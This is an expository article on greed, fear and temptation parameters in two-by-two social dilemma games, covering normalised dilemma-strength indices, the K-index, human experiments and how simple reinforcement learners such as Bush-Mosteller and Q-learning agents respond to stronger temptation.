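# Greed and Temptation Parameters in Social Dilemmas for Learning Agents

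## Social dilemmas, their four payoffs, and agents that learn

In a social dilemma, each participant has a reason to act selfishly, but everyone ends up better off if nobody does. Overfishing and pollution are the usual large-scale examples. Game theorists study these dilemmas with small games in which every combination of choices has a known payoff, and machine learning researchers study them with software agents that learn to play by trial and error. A greed or temptation parameter is a number that describes how much a player can gain by acting selfishly when the others cooperate.

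*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) distinguishes two common forms of the problem in large groups. In a public goods dilemma, each person can enjoy a shared resource without contributing to it. In a commons dilemma, people use up a resource that they all need.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue. Either would happily have both caps. Each decides alone whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both hand over their caps, each ends up with 3. If both keep them, each has 1. If Rose hands hers over and Bill keeps his, he has both caps, worth 4 to him, and she has nothing. Whatever Rose does, Bill is 1 better off keeping his cap, and the same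 is true for her. So both keep their caps and end up with 1 each, although both would have preferred to swap.

Handing over is cooperation here and keeping is defection. The table gives one player's payoff for each combination, with the letters that the literature uses:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker) |
| Defect | T = 4 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

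This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research institute RAND, had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of the two prisoners.

Greed is T − R, which is what Bill gains by keeping his cap when Rose hands hers over. Fear is P − S, the loss he avoids by keeping his cap when she keeps hers. Both equal 1 in the cap game, and they are equal in any such swap because each is the value of what the player already owns. In most games, greed and fear differ. The value of cooperation, R − P, is 2 in the cap game.

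### The four inequalities

Not every two-by-two table is a dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a definition that they took from Michael Macy and Andreas Flache's work of 2002. The payoffs have to satisfy four conditions:

1. R > P
2. R > S
3. 2R > T + S
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both

The condition R > P rules out games in which players do at least as well when both defect as when both cooperate. If Bill and Rose liked both colours equally, swapping would make neither of them better off, so they would lose nothing by both defecting.

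The condition R > S rules out games in which a cooperator does at least as well when the partner defects as when the partner cooperates. For example, if a job needs only one person and a second would get in the way, a partner who stays home isn't exploiting the one who works.

The third condition, 2R > T + S, rules out games in which the pair would do better by taking turns at exploiting each other. If T in the cap game rises from 4 to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, two players who alternate, one defecting in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, each collect 7 over two rounds, against 6 for steady cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in some games of this kind, independent coin-flipping also beats mutual cooperation, so the players don't need to coordinate. With T = 7, if both players cooperate with probability 5/6, each can expect about 3.08 per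 round, against 3 for mutual cooperation. The condition therefore limits temptation. It is equivalent to T − R < R − S, so in the cap game greed has to stay below 3 and T below 6. If T reaches 6, the game is no longer a social dilemma in this sense.

The last condition rules out games in which cooperating is at least as good as defecting, whatever the partner does. Some authors call these Harmony games.

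*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) still uses this list unchanged, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) adapts it to players with unequal payoffs by requiring that greed hold for both players or fear hold for both. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, use a different definition, which requires that a player prefer every outcome in which the partner cooperates to every outcome in which the partner defects. The best-known dilemmas satisfy both definitions, but the 2008 one excludes a few games that the four inequalities admit, such as one with R = 4, S = 0, T = 0.5 and P = 1, where a player who defects alone earns less than one whose partner also defects.

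### Three games and their equilibria

An action is dominant if it gives a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by switching alone. We can use these two ideas to work out where self-interested players could settle in each of the three standard games, using the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues.

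| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

The cap game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection is therefore dominant, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3.

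Chicken takes its name from two drivers heading straight at each other. Each would like the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. Defecting yields 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates (swerves), but 0 rather than 1 if the other player defects. Neither action is therefore dominant, and each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each settle for a hare. Neither gains by defecting while the other hunts the stag, because defecting yields a payoff of 3 instead of 4. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so the only reason to defect is the suspicion that the other hunter will.

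Chicken and the Stag Hunt each have one more equilibrium, in which both players randomise. If the partner cooperates with probability p, defecting beats cooperating on average by

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this equals 1 for every p. In Chicken it is 2p − 1 and in the Stag Hunt it is 1 − 2p, and both are zero at p = 1/2. So in either of these two games, if both players cooperate half the time, neither can gain by changing, and each earns 2 on average, which is less than they would earn from mutual cooperation.

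The formula also shows that greed and fear affect different equilibria. Mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium once greed is positive, while mutual defection is an equilibrium only if fear is at least zero. Removing greed from a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, and the players may well keep defecting.

### Agents that learn

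All of this depends on the order of the payoffs and hardly at all on the size of the differences between them. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) observe in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* that classical game theory treats the size of greed and fear as irrelevant within the Prisoner's Dilemma. A rational player who meets a stranger only once will defect whether T is 4 or 5.9. Learning agents are different because they use the payoff values themselves in their calculations.

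In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. It tries actions, receives a number as reward, and comes to repeat the actions that brought high rewards. The idea goes back to Edward Thorndike's experiments with animals at the end of the nineteenth century. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, and learning means changing that rule.

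Q-learning, a common method, works by keeping an estimate Q of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. After every step the agent adjusts the estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q ← Q + α[r + γ max Q′ − Q]

Here r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate (how far one experience moves the estimate), and max Q′ is the agent's highest estimate for any action in its new situation. For example, an agent that ignores the future (γ = 0) and learns at α = 0.1 might currently value defecting at 2. If it defects against a cooperator and receives T = 4, its estimate rises to 2.2. If T were 5, the estimate would rise to 2.3. The larger T moves the agent further towards defection, even though the order of the payoffs is the same.

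The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 by default, so a reward of 1 received 100 steps later counts for about 0.37. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would count for less than 0.0001.

An independent learner learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment, without reasoning about what they are learning. Because the other agents are learning too, this environment keeps changing. Suppose an independent learner plays the cap game with a partner that cooperates nine times in ten. Defecting earns 3.7 on average and cooperating earns 2.7. If the partner drifts to cooperating one time in ten, these averages fall to 1.3 and 0.3. All the learner's earlier estimates are then wrong, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

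In most situations of interest, players cannot cooperate or defect with a single action. A Markov game, or stochastic game, is played over many steps, and the players' joint actions change a shared state and give each player a reward. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss, 2026) specifies such a game by its agents, states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The two-by-two table is the special case with a single state. In larger games, where a player might walk around a grid and pick up food, cooperation is a property of a whole policy. Such a game is a sequential social dilemma when the payoffs from cooperating and defecting policies satisfy the four inequalities.

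### Three meanings of "greedy"

Authors in this literature use "greed" for unrelated things, which causes some confusion. Greed as T − R is a property of the game, so it is 1 in the cap game whatever the player wants. Kitts and colleagues say they mean only this payoff difference, not a thought or feeling.

Other authors use "greed" to describe the agent. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* of the "overly greedy behavior" that independent learning often produces. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) cite a result in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that moderate "greediness" in learners is best for cooperation. In this sense, two agents can differ in greed while playing the same game.

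"Epsilon-greedy" is an exploration rule and is unrelated to temptation. With probability epsilon, the agent picks an action at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value, which is called the "greedy" choice even if that action is to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues define greed as T > R and, in the same paper, train agents with an epsilon that falls from 1.0 to 0.1. In a two-action game, an agent with epsilon at 0.1 takes its less favoured action 5% of the time, so even an agent that has learned to cooperate will sometimes defect.

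Exploration can still change how much agents cooperate. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours, and varied the payoffs and the amount of exploration separately. Cooperation collapsed as exploration increased, most severely where the payoffs strongly favoured defection. The finding may not carry over to independent learners, because these agents all shared one neural network and used an exploration method other than epsilon-greedy. Even so, it justifies holding exploration fixed when testing the effect of temptation.

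### Does a stronger temptation produce more defection?

The evidence is mixed on whether learning agents defect more when defection becomes more profitable, though the Q-learning arithmetic suggests that they should. Zheng and colleagues describe a model that uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network supplies the value estimates. The temptation factor had little influence in that model, but raising the discount factor spread cooperation until it was complete. They also report on pairs of Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which ended in high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending on the learning rate and discount factor. The payoffs were the same throughout, so the size of the temptation cannot explain those differences.

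The answer also depends on what "more profitable" means. Zheng and colleagues treat as standard a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 1, S = −b, T = 1 + b and P = 0. They call b the temptation factor, but raising it increases greed and fear by the same amount. Weng and Lee also kept the two equal in their main experiments. This is a problem if greed and fear have different effects, which they may. Weng and Lee cite earlier models in which cooperation responded more to fear. Kitts and colleagues review experiments with human players, several of which found greed to be the stronger influence, while others found that either could undermine cooperation.

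Multiplying every payoff in the cap game by ten raises greed from 1 to 10 but doesn't change Bill's choice. Some learning methods, however, are sensitive to such a change. Altmann and colleagues tested a method by which agents learn to reward one another for cooperating. It reached high cooperation in one Prisoner's Dilemma but lost it when they rescaled the payoffs, even though the greed and fear inequalities still held. To be comparable across games, a measure of temptation therefore needs to be scaled by something, such as the value of cooperation, and even then it may miss something that matters to a particular learner. In a Markov game, researchers must first estimate T from what trained agents earn, because the rules don't specify it.

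## Greed and fear as payoff differences, and how to normalise them

Researchers often draw two-by-two games on a plane, with fear (P − S) on the horizontal axis and greed (T − R) on the vertical axis. The Prisoner's Dilemma lies in the upper right, Chicken in the upper left, the Stag Hunt in the lower right, and games with no dilemma in the lower left. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, call these regions defection, coexistence, bistability and harmony, respectively.

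Raw greed is a poor basis for comparing games, because rescaling the payoffs of the cap game moves it across this plane without changing anyone's choice, and games at the same point can pose very different problems. If R is 101, P is 1, T is 102 and S is 0, greed and fear are both 1, as in the cap game, but mutual defection leaves each player 100 worse off than mutual cooperation, instead of 2.

### Dividing by the value of cooperation

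The usual remedy is to divide both differences by the value of cooperation:

Dg′ = (T − R)/(R − P)

Dr′ = (P − S)/(R − P)

Both ratios stay the same if the payoffs change units, because the conversion factor cancels, or if a constant is added to every payoff, because it drops out of each difference. In the cap game both ratios are 0.5, and in the game with R = 101 both are 0.01.

| Game | Greed | Fear | Value of cooperation | Dg′ | Dr′ |
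|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cap game) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chicken | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Stag Hunt | −1 | 1 | 3 | −0.33 | 0.33 |

Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, call Dg′ the strength of the gamble-intending dilemma and Dr′ the strength of the risk-averting dilemma. These names are ambiguous because Das Bairagya, Mondal and colleagues (2021), in *Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population*, use them for the raw payoff differences.

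The divisor R − P plays no part in a single encounter, but it matters if the players will meet again, because a defector may then also be giving up future cooperation worth R − P per round. This is roughly why Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2015) introduced the normalised pair in *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games*. Older measures no longer gave a unique answer once a model included repeated play, kinship, networks or another mechanism that favours cooperation. Wang and colleagues proved that in an infinitely large, randomly mixing population, the normalised pair is enough to determine which strategies are stable under any of five such mechanisms. In their simulations, it also worked on spatial networks, except highly heterogeneous ones.

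*Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) instead divides greed and fear by the range of the payoffs, which is T − S in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This keeps both numbers between −1 and 1, but it makes greed depend on S. If S in the cap game falls from 0 to −4, greed on this scale halves from 0.25 to 0.125, even though the payoff for exploiting a cooperator has not changed.

Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, instead divided each difference by the larger of its two payoffs, so temptation is (T − R)/T and risk is (P − S)/P. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, point out that these indices stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number, but change when a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 5 to every payoff in the cap game lowers the temptation index from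 0.25 to 0.11 and the risk index from 1 to 0.17. That could matter for learning agents, whose designers often add a fixed reward or penalty per step.

### The K-index

Anatol Rapoport's index of cooperation, or K-index, is a single number:

K = (R − P)/(T − S)

Rapoport (1967) devoted a short note to it, *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Grinberg and Hristova trace it to the book that he and Albert Chammah published in 1965. The denominator is the sum of greed, fear and the value of cooperation:

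T − S = (T − R) + (P − S) + (R − P)

Dividing through by R − P gives

K = 1/(1 + Dg′ + Dr′)

For the cap game, K is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Within the Prisoner's Dilemma, K lies between 0 and 1, and a higher K means a milder dilemma. Outside it, K is hard to interpret. The Chicken and Stag Hunt games in the table both have K = 1 because their greed and fear add up to zero, but a game with no greed or fear also has K = 1.

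Even among Prisoner's Dilemmas, K depends only on the sum of normalised greed and fear. With R still at 3 and P at 1, setting T = 4.8 and S = 0.8 gives a normalised greed of 0.9 and a normalised fear of 0.1. Setting T = 3.2 and S = −0.8 swaps the two values. K is 0.5 in both games, as it is in the cap game, but a player gains 1.8 by exploiting a cooperator in the first game and only 0.2 in the second.

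### Games with one parameter

Many studies vary a single parameter and call it the strength of the dilemma or of the temptation, but what that parameter changes depends on the game.

In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c to give the partner a larger benefit b. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. Greed and fear both equal c, because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c whatever the partner does. The value of cooperation is b − c, so both normalised strengths are c/(b − c). The cap game is a donation game with c = 1 and b = 3, plus a constant of 1 on every payoff.

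*Trading Payoffs to Enlarged Neighborhoods* (Liu, Guo and Li, 2022) fixes c at 1 and varies b, which leaves raw greed and fear at 1 and changes only the value of cooperation. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) does the same in different notation, setting T − R = P − S = 1 and varying R − P. The version that Zheng and colleagues treat as standard instead holds the value of cooperation at 1 and raises greed and fear together. In all of these games normalised greed equals normalised fear, so we cannot tell from their results which of the two matters.

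Another common version sets R = 1 and P = S = 0 and varies only T, written as b. Greed is then b − 1 and fear is zero.

| Game | Dg′ | Dr′ | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | c/(b − c) | c/(b − c) | (b − c)/(b + c) |
| R = 1, S = −b, T = 1 + b, P = 0 | b | b | 1/(1 + 2b) |
| R = 1, S = P = 0, T = b | b − 1 | 0 | 1/b |

Raising "b" makes the dilemma milder in the donation game, where "b" is a benefit, but worse in the other two games, where it is a temptation.

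Changing one payoff in an ordinary table can also have more than one effect. Raising T increases only greed, and lowering S increases only fear. But raising R reduces greed and increases the value of cooperation, while raising P increases fear and reduces the value of cooperation. Gächter and colleagues criticise earlier experiments on these grounds. In one, people cooperated more as R rose, which could have been because the temptation was weaker, cooperation was worth more, or both.

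### The ceiling on temptation

The condition 2R > T + S, which keeps turn-taking from beating steady cooperation, becomes in normalised terms

Dg′ < 1 + Dr′

In the cap game, the ceiling on Dg′ is 1.5, which corresponds to T = 6. Greater fear raises the ceiling, because a player loses more on each turn as the victim when S is lower. With S = −1, T could go up to 7.

The donation game never reaches the ceiling because its greed and fear are equal. The game in which only T varies has no fear, so it reaches the ceiling at b = 2. Above that value, the players would do best by alternating, so a study that raises b further is no longer testing a stronger version of the same dilemma.

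Kitts and colleagues also require T + S > 2P in the settings they study, which means that the pair earns more in total with one cooperator than with none. This condition limits fear in the same way, requiring Dr′ < 1 + Dg′. In the cap game, S would have to stay above −2.

Valencia-Romero and Grogan note that most research stays well inside these limits, keeping both normalised greed and normalised fear between −1 and 1. They calculate that, on the range-based scale, these values cover the whole harmony region but only a sixth of the Prisoner's Dilemma region.

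### Retaliation and the discount factor

If the same two players meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can outweigh greed. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates with such a partner receives R in every round. With a discount factor γ per round, that is worth R/(1 − γ). A player who defects receives T once and P from then on, which is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

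R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ)

Multiplying by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = Dg′/(1 + Dg′)

In the cap game the threshold is 1/3. If T rises towards its ceiling of 6, the threshold rises towards 0.6. The threshold depends on greed and not on fear, because a player who defects first never receives S. It also differs between the two games above with the same K. The game with normalised greed of 0.9 needs a discount factor of at least 0.47, and the one with 0.1 needs at least 0.09.

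The discount factor here applies to a whole round. In a Markov game, agents discount every step, and a partner may need many steps to retaliate. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and retaliation ten steps away, the effective factor is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That is barely enough for the cap game, and it is below the threshold of 0.5 that applies if T is 5 instead of 4.

People respond to this threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from experiments on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and found that cooperation was more likely when an equilibrium could support it. But individual players do not always follow the logic of the threat. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment on repeated play against robot opponents, some people defected after cooperating, perhaps because they expected the rounds to end soon, and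 others cooperated after defecting, which was a strategic error.

### How many cooperators a Stag Hunt needs

Fear matters when players are unsure whether others will cooperate. The earlier formula for the average gain from defecting against a partner who cooperates with probability p also applies to a population in which a share p cooperates and players meet at random. Setting it to zero gives the share at which both actions do equally well:

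p* = (P − S)/[(P − S) − (T − R)] = Dr′/(Dr′ − Dg′)

In the Stag Hunt from the table, p* is one half. When more than half of the population hunts stag, doing so has the higher payoff and cooperation spreads. Below that share, hunting hares has the higher payoff. If S falls from 0 to −2, fear rises to 3 and p* rises to three quarters. If instead T falls from 3 to 1, greed falls to −3 and p* falls to one quarter. The value of cooperation cancels out of p*, so raw and normalised greed and fear give the same threshold.

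Chicken has the same formula but the opposite dynamics. Cooperation has a higher payoff than defection when cooperators are rare, so the population moves towards p* from either side. A stronger temptation therefore reduces cooperation gradually. Raising T from 4 to 4.5 in the Chicken game lowers p* from 0.5 to 0.4.

Ito and Tanimoto's equations connect the Stag Hunt with retaliation. If two players will meet again with probability w after each round, and retaliators play against permanent defectors, the normalised strengths over the whole series of rounds become

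Dg′ − w(1 + Dg′) for greed, and (1 − w)Dr′ for fear.

Greed reaches zero exactly at the retaliation threshold, w = Dg′/(1 + Dg′). Fear shrinks but stays positive for any w below 1. Repetition can therefore turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, but it cannot remove the dilemma altogether. At w = 0.5 the cap game has greed of −0.25 and fear of 0.25, and retaliating does as well as defecting only if at least half the population retaliates. If S were −2 instead of 0, the threshold on w would still be 1/3, but retaliators would have to make up three quarters of the population. So a high discount factor does not guarantee that agents who start out defecting will learn to cooperate.

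### How well the indices predict what people do

Experiments with people give conflicting results about greed and fear, and more consistent results about the value of cooperation. Mengel pooled 96 studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma with more than 3,500 participants in total. Her risk index best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and her temptation index best explained those between games with a fixed number of repetitions.

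Gächter and colleagues reanalysed her 73 one-shot games and found that the estimated effect of risk depended on which games they included. In 30 of the games, T was so high that taking turns would have matched or beaten mutual cooperation. Among the 36 games that satisfied both T > R > P > S and the ceiling on T, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect, and the estimated effect of risk was −0.05, compared with −0.26 in the full set. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that games above the ceiling can distort conclusions about ordinary dilemmas.

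They then designed eight games that varied temptation, risk and the value of cooperation independently. R was always 500, T was 600 or 800, and P was 200 or 400. In one study, students and online workers each played all eight without learning the results between games. Higher temptation reduced cooperation in both groups. Among the students, raising T from 600 to 800 cut cooperation from 49% to 36% when P was 200 and S was 90. Risk had no significant effect. But when 1,609 other people each played just one of the games, only the value of cooperation still had a significant effect. People may respond to the size of a temptation mainly when they can compare it with others they have seen.

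Results were similar with normalised greed and fear. Among people who played all eight games, cooperation generally fell as normalised greed rose, though not significantly for online workers when cooperation was worth little. Normalised fear had no significant effect unless the analysis controlled for players' expectations of their partners, and then only a weak one among students. Ahn and colleagues had also found both measures useful for predicting choices in four one-shot games. They varied only T and S, which cleanly separates greed from fear, and found that greed had the larger effect. However, their participants learned the results between games, which influenced their choices.

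The K-index predicted cooperation moderately well. Across 24 average cooperation rates from Gächter and colleagues' two studies, a rise of 0.1 in K went with about 3 percentage points more cooperation, and K accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Some of that success probably comes from R − P, the numerator of K. Gächter and colleagues also cite several studies in which games with the same K produced different rates of cooperation.

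### Greed and fear on networks

In simulations, whether one number is enough depends on how agents change their behaviour. Richter (2019), in *Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games*, studied networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours and payoffs only slightly influence which strategies spread. Selection then favours cooperation if

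σ > 1 + Dg′ + Dr′

where σ depends on the network and on where the cooperators are. The right-hand side is 1/K, so K is exactly the right index for this model, and greed and fear are interchangeable. For a single cooperator among 12 players with three neighbours each, σ is 1.5, so K must exceed 0.67. The most favourable arrangement that Richter found had a σ of 1.92, which the cap game narrowly misses because its 1/K is 2.

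Kitts and colleagues used a different rule and found that greed and fear had different effects. Their agents sat on a grid, played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of their eight neighbours, and then copied the neighbour who had earned the most, if that neighbour had earned more than they had. The value of cooperation was always 8. Greed and fear each varied from near 0 to 8, so their normalised strengths ranged from near 0 to 1. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for every combination of greed and fear at each of five starting levels of cooperation, about 13 million runs in all.

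One sharp boundary in the results does depend on K. On a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, each cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and earns 5R + 3S. Each defector on the border earns 3T + 5P. These payoffs are equal when 5(R − P) = 3(T − S), or K = 0.6. Above that value, cooperation can spread across the grid from a large enough cluster.

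Other boundaries depend on greed alone. A cooperator in the middle of a cluster meets only cooperators, so it earns 8R and S doesn't affect it. A defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 5T + 3P, which exceeds 8R once normalised greed is above 0.6. This matches one of the critical values that Kitts and colleagues report. Above such values, defectors can break up clusters that would otherwise survive, however low fear is. The two earlier games with K = 0.5 are on opposite sides of this boundary, with normalised greed of 0.9 and 0.1. The cap game, at 0.5, is just below it.

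The order in which payoffs changed also mattered. With greed at 3.4, lowering fear from 2.0 to 1.9 moved the grid across the K = 0.6 boundary. Cooperation became widespread and remained so after fear returned to 2.0. In a run where high fear confined cooperation to small clusters, raising greed from 4 to 6 destroyed many of those clusters, and lowering it back to 4 did not restore them. Kitts and colleagues repeated their experiments on a real network of 2,400 large American companies linked by shared directors, and report that their conclusions about greed and fear held there too.

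## How simple learners respond to a stronger temptation

Agents in the grid simulations of Kitts and colleagues copied the neighbour who had earned the most, but a reinforcement learner needs no information about what others earned. The simplest of these learners have only two actions, cooperate and defect, so an experimenter can set greed and fear exactly and see the effect of increasing T.

### A learner with an aspiration

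In 2002 Macy and Flache studied a learner based on a model that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had published in 1955. The agent has a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level A, which is the payoff it treats as good enough. Izquierdo and colleagues, who replicated the work in 2008, describe a round as follows:

1. Each player picks an action at random, according to its current probabilities, and receives a payoff.
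2. Each player computes a stimulus, s = (payoff − A)/M, where M is the largest distance between A and any of the four payoffs. The stimulus lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the payoff beat the aspiration.
3. Each player adjusts the probability q of the action it has just taken. If s is positive, q rises by l·s·(1 − q). If s is negative, q falls by l·|s|·q. The learning rate l lies between 0 and 1.

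The game that Macy and Flache studied most has the payoffs of the cap game (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and an aspiration of 2, so M is 2. For a player who currently cooperates half the time and learns at l = 0.5, the four outcomes have these effects:

| Outcome | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
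| Player defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both defect | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |

Mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1, which is below their aspiration, so both become more likely to cooperate. This is why cooperation doesn't die out.

If both players cooperate with probability p, the average change in p, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals

l(1 − p)(½ − p − p²).

The expected change in p is zero at p = 0.37, and p tends to rise below that value and fall above it. Macy and Flache called such a point a self-correcting equilibrium. Izquierdo and colleagues tightened the definition by requiring nearby states to return to the point, because the original definition also included a point in a Stag Hunt from which small deviations grow.

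The average change is also zero at p = 1. If both players are certain to cooperate, they receive 3 every round, which satisfies them. This self-reinforcing equilibrium is absorbing, meaning that players who reach it never leave. Certain mutual defection is not absorbing here because it leaves both players dissatisfied.

Players move from a cooperation probability of 0.37 towards 1 by luck. At 0.37, they both cooperate in about 13% of rounds. With l = 0.5, each such round closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, which makes the next one more likely. A single defection when both are close to 1 sends both back to about 0.5. Near 1, the probability is therefore most likely to rise in any given round, although its average change is negative. Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that two players who have reached 0.9 have a 44% chance of never defecting again. If their run of cooperation breaks,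 another can start later. Izquierdo and colleagues had already proved in 2007 that the pair converges to mutual cooperation with probability 1. That result holds for any T, provided the aspiration is below R and above both P and S.

### Raising T from 4 to 5

Raising T to 5 doubles greed from 1 to 2. M becomes 3, so the stimulus for exploiting a cooperator stays at 1, while the other three shrink in magnitude to 1/3 for R, −1/3 for P and −2/3 for S. Repeating the calculation gives a self-correcting equilibrium of p = 1/3, so cooperation falls from 37% to 33%.

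The reason is easier to see in general form. As long as the aspiration lies between P and R, the average change is zero when

((1 − p)/p)² = 1 + (greed + fear)/(A − P).

The right-hand side is 3 in the original game and 4 when T is 5. At T = 6, where taking turns would match steady cooperation, it is 5, which gives p = 0.31. With no greed, it would be 2, which gives p = 0.41. The whole range of temptation that the definition of a dilemma allows therefore changes cooperation by about ten percentage points. Feedback in the model dampens the effect. As players cooperate less, there are fewer cooperators to exploit and more rounds of mutual defection, and both push p back up.

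Greed and fear enter this formula only through their sum, as they do in the K-index, so lowering S by 1 has the same effect as raising T by 1. Lowering the aspiration A from 2 to 1.5 while T stays at 4 also gives 0.31, the same as raising T to 6.

Mutual cooperation remains absorbing at T = 5 because it requires only that R exceed the aspiration, and nobody receives T when nobody defects. But a larger T makes the absorbing state harder to reach. Since M grows with T, the stimulus for mutual cooperation falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and each round of mutual cooperation closes a sixth of the remaining distance to certain cooperation instead of a quarter. The chance that players who cooperate with probability 0.9 never defect again drops from 44% to 29%. This effect is much bigger than the shift from 37% to 33%, but it comes from how the model scales its stimuli and might vanish under a different scaling.

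### Slow learning and mistakes

Izquierdo and colleagues began their replication because Macy and Flache had reported simulations that "locked in" to mutual cooperation, in some experiments on every run. This was puzzling because, under the model's rules, a probability that starts below 1 can approach 1 but never reach it. If a simulated probability reaches exactly 1, the cause may be rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

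The replication found that the speed of learning mattered greatly. With the original payoffs, l = 0.5 and both players starting at 0.5, nearly all of 1,000 runs were close to certain cooperation after 512 rounds. With l = 1/16, the runs were still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. At the slower rate, each cooperative round closes only 1/32 of the distance to 1, so players must happen to cooperate many times in a row to get close to it. From 0.37, the chance that an unbroken run starts at any given moment is about 1 in 700 for the fast learners and about 10⁻²² for the slow ones. Less direct routes to cooperation exist, but they evidently didn't help much. An experimenter who stopped after a million rounds would report 37% cooperation from slow learners and nearly 100% from fast ones, in the same game with the same temptation.

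Mistakes undo some of this. Izquierdo and colleagues let each player occasionally take the action it had not chosen, which rules out an endless run of cooperation. When players made a mistake once in a thousand choices, fast learners repeatedly stopped cooperating but soon resumed. Players with l = 0.25 took much longer to resume and spent more of their time near 0.37.

Mistakes do more damage when the aspiration is low. With A at 0.5, a payoff of 1 is satisfactory, so mutual defection becomes absorbing too. Without mistakes, pairs that started at 0.9 ended up cooperating in about 70% of runs and defecting in the rest. With mistakes, mutual defection appeared to be the only lasting outcome in the simulations. One mistaken defection is enough to break up cooperation. But when one of two defectors cooperates by mistake, it gets 0 and its partner gets 4, so both learn to defect.

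The strength of the dilemma has a clearer effect when these learners have several partners. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* reports simulations of Bush-Mosteller learners playing the donation game on networks. A fixed network raised cooperation only if the benefit-to-cost ratio was large relative to each player's number of neighbours. A larger ratio means lower normalised greed and fear, so a milder dilemma produced more cooperation here.

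### Q-learners in pairs

A Q-learner estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, where the state is whatever the agent observes before it acts. If the agent observes nothing, the next state is the same whichever action it takes, so the discounted future value adds the same amount to its estimates for cooperating and defecting. The discount factor then gives the agent no reason to cooperate, and it should learn to defect against a partner whose behavior doesn't change.

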